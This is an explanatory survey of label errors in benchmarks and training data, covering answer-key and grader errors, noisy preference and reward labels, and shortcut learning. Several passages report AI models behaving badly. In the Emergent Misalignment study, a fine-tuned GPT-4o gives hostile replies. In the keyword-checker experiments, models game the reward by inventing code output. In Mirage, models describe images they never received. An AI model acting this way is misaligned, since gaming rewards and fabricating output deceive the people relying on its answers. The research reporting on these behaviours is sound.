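Jin and colleagues corrected 41 queries in the answer key, but they also rewrote 19 questions and 17 of the accompanying hints. The ranking after correcting only the queries had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after all the corrections, so clearer questions probably account for part of the change. The team also revised items for up to three rounds to reach agreement with a reviewing program built on OpenAI's o3, which may have helped systems that interpret questions the way o3 does.

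Even so, BIRD's error rate is high enough to make its ranking doubtful. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 37% of the development set's answer keys are still wrong after BIRD's makers released corrections in November 2025. They found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 items from an earlier version, and the update left 47 of them unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that a gap of less than 5.09 points between two systems on this set is not reliable. Correcting one item can change each system's number of correct answers by at most one, so it can change the gap between two systems by at most two. If 564 corrections each changed the gap by two in a random direction, the typical total change would be 2√564/1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645, for 95% confidence, gives 5.09. By this standard, the top system cannot be distinguished from the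 next 20.

They call the calculation conservative because similar systems would usually gain or lose together. But it also assumes that corrections favor neither system on average. In the sample that Jin and colleagues corrected, CHESS gained 19 points while SFT CodeS-15B lost 4, so the gap between them changed by 23 points. When systems differ this much in how often they repeat the annotators' mistakes, corrections could reverse even a 5-point lead.

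BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which outsiders can't check. Zhou and colleagues found that this ranking agreed with the one on the development set more closely (τ = 0.66) than they had predicted from their noise estimate (0.41). They suggest that the two sets share the same kinds of errors, but acknowledge the less worrying possibility that their calculation overstates the noise.

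### Errors by the grader

Grading can go wrong even when the answer key is perfect. Models can write the same mathematical answer in many ways, so benchmark makers often use another language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared two such graders on Omni-MATH-2, the paper's cleaned version of a collection of olympiad problems. Omni-Judge, a small model that the original benchmark's makers had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded the same answers to 4,181 problems.

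| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the grader moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. Two mathematicians then reviewed 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Excluding 14 faulty problems, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases, usually because it didn't recognize that two answers were equivalent. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key gave 1/2 + √93/6.

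Grading errors like these affect some models more than others. If GPT-5 mini graded every answer correctly, Omni-Judge must have marked at least 7% of Gemini's correct answers wrong, while its mistakes on Kimi's answers roughly cancelled out. The gap between the two judges' scores for Gemini also grew with difficulty, with Omni-Judge's score 3.3 points lower on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest. For Kimi, Omni-Judge's score on the hardest quarter was 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini's.

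The review shows that Omni-Judge is a poor grader for these models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is reliable. The mathematicians reviewed only cases where the two graders disagreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that both made. Such mistakes were common on flawed problems, which the researchers had set aside. GPT-5 correctly reported that 28 problems lacked a figure or other information needed to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 of these replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

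### When to trust a gap

Even if every answer key is right, a gap between two models is good evidence that one is better only if it is larger than chance would typically produce. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 100 of those questions. If the models are equally good, the gap between their scores will typically vary by √100/1,000, or 1 percentage point, so a lead of less than about 2 points could easily be luck.

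The lead must also be too large for wrong keys to explain. Since *b* can't differ between models by more than 100 points, wrong keys alone can't produce a lead larger than *e*. A 7-point lead on MMLU meets this standard, but a lead on BIRD's development set would have to exceed about 37 points. The standard is very strict, and a smaller lead is often real, particularly if the models had similar training and so probably match wrong keys about equally often. A smaller lead is more doubtful if one model trained on the benchmark's own training set or may have seen its answers.

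Many current comparisons fall well short of this standard. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers identifying the intended meaning of a word, reports that leading systems score within a point of one another. When the gaps are that small, a few percent of wrong labels can determine the ranking. The paper also describes a way to check for memorization. If a model has memorized the public labels, its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels reviewers correct.

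Reviewers can settle a close comparison between two models by checking only the questions the models answered differently. When both gave the same answer, correcting the answer key changes their scores equally. Questions that both models got "wrong" still need checking if their answers differ, because one of them may be right. If the models agree on 850 of 1,000 questions, reviewers need to check only the other 150. If the lead is still larger than chance would produce after those corrections, errors in the answer key do not explain it.

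*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a related method for estimating a single corrected score. The method predicts which labels are wrong, sends experts the ones that matter most to the score, and calculates a range for the corrected score that is valid no matter when the experts stop checking. In the paper's experiments, it usually needed far fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee. For free-form answers, reviewers should also check a sample of the grader's verdicts for each model, because a grader may reject one model's correct answers more often than another's.

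## What do wrong labels in training data do to a model?

A model learns from many examples, so a single wrong label in a large training set usually makes no visible difference. The effect of wrong labels depends on how common they are and, even more, on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is *uniform* if every example has the same chance of getting a wrong label and every wrong label is equally likely, as when an annotator's finger slips at random. It is *class-dependent* if the chance of a wrong label depends on the true label, as when annotators miss toxic comments more often than they flag harmless ones. It is *example-dependent* if the chance also depends on the example itself, as when annotators miss toxic comments mainly in slang they don't know.

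Uniform noise can average out. Suppose annotators record toxic comments as +1 and harmless ones as −1, and each label flips with probability *r*. The average recorded label of a toxic comment is then

(1 − r)(+1) + r(−1) = 1 − 2r

and that of a harmless comment is −(1 − 2r). The averages still have opposite signs, but the signal that separates them has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2r. Random variation in an average of *n* labels falls in proportion to 1/√n. To make up for the weaker signal, √n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2r), so the amount of data has to grow by roughly 1/(1 − 2r)².

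| Share of labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | No amount is enough |

Class-dependent noise also weakens the signal, and it moves the boundary between the classes. If annotators miss 60% of toxic comments and never flag a harmless one, the average label of a toxic comment is −0.2, where +1 means toxic and −1 means harmless. A model trained on these labels will call nearly everything harmless, however much data it gets. But it will still give toxic comments higher scores than harmless ones, so its developers can repair it by lowering the cutoff.

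No cutoff can correct label noise that depends on the example. If annotators mark 70% of toxic comments in a certain slang as harmless, the model learns to classify such comments as harmless, and more labels from the same annotators make it more confident in those predictions.

### Memorization and robustness

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000 pictures with a random one. Standard networks learned to reproduce essentially all the random labels without any change to the training settings. They classified about 10% of new pictures correctly, as expected from random guessing among ten categories. On ImageNet, a network matched more than 90% of random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. A large network can therefore memorize wrong labels one by one, whereas the argument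 that a larger sample offsets label errors assumes that the network averages over similar examples.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and co-authors kept the correctly labeled handwritten digits of MNIST and added as many as 100 randomly labeled examples for each one. Networks trained on this data still recognized more than 90% of new digits.

The results are compatible because the labels in the second experiment still carried some information about the right digit. Of 100 random labels spread over ten digits, about 10 are right by luck. Adding the clean label gives about 11 labels for the right digit and about 10 for each of the others. A network that averages over enough images can detect this small lead. The labels in the first experiment had no such lead, so the network could only memorize them.

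### Why artificial noise is a poor guide

Both experiments used randomly generated wrong labels. Researchers still test methods this way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol for preference data, which is to pick a fixed share of the pairs at random and swap the preferred and rejected answers.

Annotators tend to make the same mistakes on the same confusing examples, so a model can't average those mistakes out as it can labels flipped at random. Some experiments use errors that are even easier to average out. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a study of reinforcement learning on programming problems, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye drew new random errors each time a problem came up again in training, whereas a faulty test in a real dataset gives the same wrong verdict every time.

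Artificial noise can also exaggerate the harm from wrong labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained a model on mathematics problems whose answers they had replaced with random numbers, and the model performed worse than it had before training. Training on plausible wrong answers did much less damage.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

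A language model trained to imitate example answers can learn something useful even from answers with wrong conclusions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li and co-authors trained a model on long worked solutions to hard problems. Training on solutions that reached wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. Apparently, the model already knew most of the mathematics and was learning how to lay out, check and revise an argument.

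Training a model on consistently bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in others. Jan Betley and co-authors, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful or hostile replies to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests were for insecure code to use in a security class. The bad answers in this experiment were deliberate, and ordinary annotation errors are rarely so uniform.

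The clearest evidence on real annotator errors comes from *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. The task is to choose which of a word's dictionary senses fits a sentence, for example whether "field" means enclosed farmland or a battleground. For years the standard systems learned from SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words in context that people had labeled with WordNet senses, and their scores had stalled at around 80%. The researchers had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor for $866. It chose a different sense for 21.3% of the words and 30% of the verbs. They then retrained three older systems, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, changing only the labels.

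| System | Original test labels: before | After | Corrected test labels: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

Scores rose on both the original and the corrected test labels, which people had assigned before GPT-5.5 existed. If the new training labels had only taught the systems GPT-5.5's habits, scores on the original labels should have dropped. Labels from Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, gave similar gains for $155. The gains were larger on the corrected test, where a system no longer loses credit for correctly answering a mislabeled item.

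Errors in a fifth of SemCor's 226,036 labels should have mostly averaged out if they were uniform, but they seem to have favored each word's most common sense, which WordNet lists first. First senses made up 73.7% of the original labels and 68.1% of the new ones. On the test items, the retrained systems gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in a rarer sense and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their first sense. The old systems had apparently learned the annotators' habit of choosing the first sense too often.

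The 21.3% is a rate of disagreement, and nobody has checked how many of the changed labels were wrong. Many verb senses are so close that professional lexicographers disagree about them too. GPT-5.5's training data may also have included the public test sets, and the model may have learned their conventions, though it would have had to apply them to different sentences. The gain is still large. New labels raised BEM's score on the original test by 3.4 points, more than the further 2.6 points gained by replacing its 2020 design with a modern one.

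### Wrong preference labels

Some developers train a separate reward model on preference pairs and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Others use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. With either method, a swapped label teaches the model to favor the worse answer. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), the damage can grow when developers use a separate reward model, because reinforcement learning amplifies the reward model's mistakes.

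The same paper estimates that 38.97% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are noisy. Randomly flipping labels at that rate would multiply the data needed by about 20. The figure probably includes much legitimate disagreement, as in other preference datasets. The paper also argues that noise varies by example, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts.

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the average reward of models trained with DPO fell from 877 without added noise to 729 with a low level of noise and 400 with a high level. The usual check on preference training, which measures how accurately a model predicts the answer people prefer, can miss this kind of damage. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that as label noise increased, one method's predictions became slightly more accurate,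 while the answers it wrote won fewer comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

The most disputed results come from reinforcement learning, where a checking program rewards answers that match a key or pass tests. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct answer keys raised its score by 29.1 points. Keys containing the model's own wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

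Coin tosses carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Shao and colleagues trace it to a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update. With random rewards, this limit also strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit was reasoning in Python code, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy by only about 11 percentage points, so the habit explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards. The accuracy of Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit, mostly stayed the same or fell.

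Zhu and Kang objected that many of the "wrong" answers were right. They found 8 correct ones in a random sample of 20, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the dataset and trained the same model again. It now scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. It had learned little from the wrong answers except the format. Because it already tended to give these answers, it received far more reward from them than from correct keys, and training pushed it less to explore.

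In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen benchmark problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model could complete any problems from a benchmark released after the Qwen model. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

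This is good evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen models, but it doesn't show that contamination explains everything, because long sums may not involve the same behaviors as competition problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model whose training inputs were strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens, which suggests that the instruction alone can bring out useful behavior that random rewards then strengthen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a more basic objection to papers of this kind, arguing that training should at least beat giving the untrained model a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues now warn in their revised abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

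### When only some rewards are wrong

Few real answer keys are entirely wrong, so experiments with partial noise are more relevant to practice. As with ordinary labels, errors weaken the training signal. If the checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, right answers earn on average 1 − a − b more reward than wrong ones. The model should learn more slowly as this difference shrinks, learn nothing if it is zero and get worse if it is negative. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that results on code generation are broadly consistent with this, except that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones.

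The distribution of errors within a group of attempts also matters, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Plesner and colleagues tried reversing all the verdicts on a problem at once. If one attempt in eight was right, the reversal rewards the other seven and penalizes that one by exactly as much as it should have gained. With 10% of groups reversed, 90% of updates are still correct, whereas reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts puts at least one error into 57% of groups of eight. The model's best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with reversed groups and 0.864 with individually reversed verdicts, though some of these figures come from only two training runs.

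Tolerance of wrong labels varies widely between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers used in reinforcement learning with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. Llama fitted wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as right ones, and often reached a rewarded answer by reasoning that didn't support it. Training a small Llama model on more mathematical text and then on worked solutions made it much more tolerant. Tolerance therefore seems to depend largely on what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and a result for one model family is weak evidence about another.

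*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a rule. The models learned to add and subtract decimals, so the true answers were known. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a checker that rejected right answers written in a certain format, because the models stopped using that format. A checker that accepted near misses was worse. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, which left the models nothing to learn from, and their accuracy leveled off too low.

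They also built checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though they stopped improving early. When it was "python", they learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of such a collapse, because training can make even very rare mistakes more common.

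| Training task | Errors in the reward | Loss compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Python exercises (Plesner and colleagues) | 20% of groups reversed at random | Under 1 point, but possibly up to 2.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B (Lv and co-workers, cited by Gupta and Joshi) | 40% of questions reversed at random | 3.8 points |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Zhu and Kang) | 10% of keys replaced with the model's wrong answers | 1.5 points |
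| Database queries, five models (Zhu and Kang) | Real errors in 62% of items | 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Arithmetic (Egashira and colleagues) | Any answer with "python" accepted | 85 points |

The database result is the most useful of these because annotators made the errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training items from BIRD, the benchmark with the unstable leaderboard, and trained models on both versions. They tested the models on a separately corrected set, so errors in the test can't explain the gap between them. But BIRD has unusually many errors, and the result doesn't show how much a 5% error rate would harm a model.

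Other natural errors have done less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a checker had rejected many correct mathematics answers, and fixing the checker raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. In another, tests that accepted some incorrect programs inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

### Remedies and how they backfire

The simplest remedy is to remove suspicious examples, but rare examples look suspicious too. Deleting every ImageNet validation image that Northcutt and colleagues flagged would remove 2,250 mislabeled images and roughly 3,190 correctly labeled ones. The correctly labeled images would include many unusual views and uncommon varieties, which are the most important examples for a model to learn from. In SemCor, a filter built on a system that favors first senses would tend to flag correct labels for rarer senses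 and keep first-sense labels that annotators chose carelessly.

Reweighting is a milder alternative to removing examples. It keeps an example in the training set but gives it less weight if the model assigns it a low probability. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several such methods for preference data, including one that gives less weight to pairs when the model is very uncertain about them. Reweighting also reduces the influence of rare but correct examples.

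A *robust loss* limits how much any single example can change the model. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The ordinary loss, −log *q*, has a gradient of size 1 − *q* with respect to that label's score. For the robust loss 1 − *q*, the size is *q*(1 − *q*). If the model gives a picture's label a probability of only 0.01, switching to the robust loss reduces the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01. This protects the model from a mislabeled cat, but the model also learns little from a correctly labeled animal that it has never seen before.

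Another kind of robust loss subtracts the expected effect of the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO. If a share ε of the preference labels are swapped, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded order − ε × loss for the reverse order] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random swaps, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, but it is less stable. At ε = 0.4, the recorded order has a weight of 3 and the reverse order −2, so chance variation in the data has a much larger effect. The correction also needs the right value of ε. The guide suggests that most real datasets fall between 0.05 and 0.2, far below the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF. Correcting for noise that isn't there can reduce accuracy, and in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* plain DPO beat the robust methods when the labels were clean.

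Corrections like this assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang tested one on mathematics problems where half the answer keys were wrong, and gave it the true error rate. Neither it nor four other improved algorithms consistently beat the basic one, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than the basic algorithm trained with clean keys. The correction also did not reliably help with the real errors in BIRD.

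Relabeling corrects the errors directly, and it has produced the best results in this area. It can be done during training without annotators. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reports that early in training, accuracy improves about equally on problems with right and wrong answer keys. Its method replaces a suspect key with the model's most common answer, but only if that answer is becoming more frequent and has stayed the same over several updates. These conditions matter because a model's most common answer can be consistently wrong. When Rahman and colleagues used the majority answer as the only key, a Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed into giving the same answer every time.

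Relabeling with a stronger model carries a similar risk, because that model's systematic errors end up in the new training labels. The SemCor team guarded against this by testing on human labels that were not part of the relabeling. It also kept each original label beside the new one, so other researchers can train on either version and check which changes helped.

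## How do models exploit accidental patterns in a dataset?

A model can learn to rely on a spurious cue, such as a word that appears mostly under one label, even when every label in the dataset is correct. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Relabeling doesn't help, because the problem is which examples the dataset contains.

### Sentences that give away the label

The best-studied case is entailment, or natural language inference, where a system decides whether a *hypothesis* must be true, might be true or must be false, given a *premise*. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, crowdworkers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis said there were "at least three people" on the dock, the possible one said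 she was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one said she was "not taking money" for them.

People who write many such sentences fall back on habits. Workers often contradicted a caption by adding "nobody" or "no", or by writing that the person was asleep, which rules out almost any activity. They added reasons and adjectives to write sentences that might be true, and replaced "dog" with "animal" or left words out to write true ones. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample answers included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

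In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets. In their SNLI word counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Paullada and colleagues rely on such experiments in their survey.

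To estimate how much such cues inflate scores, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that a classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone and pairs it had labeled incorrectly. The best full model they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Part of that gap may come from mislabeled and difficult pairs, which also end up in the second group. The model was probably using the premise to reach 72.7% there, because the hypothesis alone had led the classifier to the wrong label on every pair.

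A model can sometimes succeed legitimately without seeing the premise. On one of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues' network scored 86.6% this way, above the best published result of 80.6%. The dataset's hypotheses included claims that certain experts, or a campaign, were sentient, which anyone could judge without context. Such items test inference poorly, but the pattern behind them reflects a fact about the world.

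### Annotators' habits as cues

A model can also learn who wrote an example. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets written by crowdworkers. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions. BERT, a standard language model of the time, could often recognize the most productive writers from their questions. When the researchers added the writer's ID to each question, BERT's accuracy at answering the questions rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

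They then tested BERT on questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of writers they tried. To check whether those writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of the questions by each of the most productive writers into the training set, without enlarging it. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. Some of the gain may come from a writer's favorite topics rather than wording. MultiNLI, with 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

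Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets, since a random split puts each writer's habits in both.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In medical images, the cue can come from where the data was collected. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, partly because many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to leave the ward.

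The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of the others. A program that ignores the lungs and always ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones will be right when the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH (0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73). It will also get half of the same-hospital pairs right by chance (another 0.13). Its AUC is therefore about 0.86.

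A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network, which had supplied no training data. Another network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

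Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. Still, every imbalance raised the score at the original hospitals and lowered it elsewhere.

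Testing at another hospital exposes this cue only because the cue is absent there. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### What withholding part of the input can show

A *partial-input baseline* is the score a model gets when part of the input is missing. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses several for multiple-choice questions about images. Models answer each question with the full input, then without the question text, without the image, and with only the answer options.

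If a model scores well when given only part of each input, that part is enough to predict many of the recorded answers. A full-input score that is no higher is not evidence of the ability the benchmark was meant to test. However, a high partial-input score doesn't prove that a model given the full input ignores the rest of it, or that the labels are wrong.

A low score on a test that hides part of the input does not rule out accidental cues, because some cues depend on both parts. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Word overlap is therefore a cue, but a test that hides the premise cannot detect it. A stronger classifier might also find cues that a weaker one missed.

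A model does not necessarily learn every pattern in its training data, so finding out whether it uses a particular cue takes a separate experiment. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model edit sentence pairs to remove a suspected cue without changing the correct label, then measured how far a classifier's prediction moved. On MultiNLI, they confirmed nine of ten suspected cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. RoBERTa did not use the contradiction cues that BERT relied on, although both were trained on the same data. In a test on sentiment, neither the cues nor their removal made a meaningful difference to the classifier's predictions.

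### Image questions answered without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. The prompts did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described images they had never received.

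That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each in this study, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 51 points with images and 22.9 without, so the model kept 45% of its accuracy above chance, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

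The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the large image models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. So a high score on ReXVQA doesn't establish that a model reads X-rays, though the other models may have read them.

Models can answer questions about an image without seeing it, either because they know the subject or because the test has predictable answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by training a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and scoring it on the rest. The process repeats until every question has been held out once, as in confident learning. The gain over the model's score before this training measures what it can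 learn from patterns in the test.

Training raised the score on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer 2. Training made almost no difference on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge. Designers can vary the answers to counting questions, but a model can still use what it has learned about the approximate height of a refrigerator.

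The prompt also affects how well models answer without the image. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Tests that mention the missing image in the prompt, as *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* does, may therefore underestimate how often models can answer without it. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, avoids this by removing the image and leaving the prompt unchanged.

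These shortcuts may distort scores more than rankings. For *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without seeing the images, and dropped the 40.7% that the models got right too often. They then removed questions that were too easy or faulty, leaving 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their ranking barely changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.98).

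### Repairs that leave new cues

*Adversarial filtering* removes examples that a classifier can predict too easily. AFLite, a method that Brown and colleagues adapt, trains classifiers on part of the data, tests them on the rest, drops the examples they predict most reliably, and repeats. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues released a version made with hand-written filters, which removed 54% of the questions. On this version, the score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. It stayed at 12.4 when the same number of questions was removed at random.

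Filtering can also reverse a cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Something similar probably happened when Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Even if the models had guessed independently, this rule would have removed 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of four-option questions. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had kept only questions on which the text led these models to a wrong answer, so any reliance on the text now lowered their scores. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks filtered this way, but that doesn't show which model interprets images best.

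*Rebalancing* changes how often each answer occurs. In VQA-CP, the rearranged benchmark of questions about pictures, the usual answers differ between training and test, so a model that memorizes the usual training answers should fail. But a model can also exploit the reversal. Suppose "yes" is right for 80% of one kind of question in training and 20% in the test. A model that always gives the rarer training answer, "no", will score 80% on those test questions without seeing a picture. This helps explain how randomly generated answers could do well on VQA-CP. A developer who keeps whichever method scores best on the test could select for this trick without noticing.

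*Counterfactual examples* come in pairs that differ in something that changes the answer. VQA v2, another revision of the same benchmark, pairs the same question with two pictures that require different answers, so a model can't rely on the question alone. But editing examples can leave traces that give away the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether models recognize unanswerable questions. In one test, the makers had hidden parts of the images, and a classifier could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable items using only the images. In another, the makers had removed answer options or used standard phrases, and the text alone was enough to tell the items apart.

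### Preference tests decided by style

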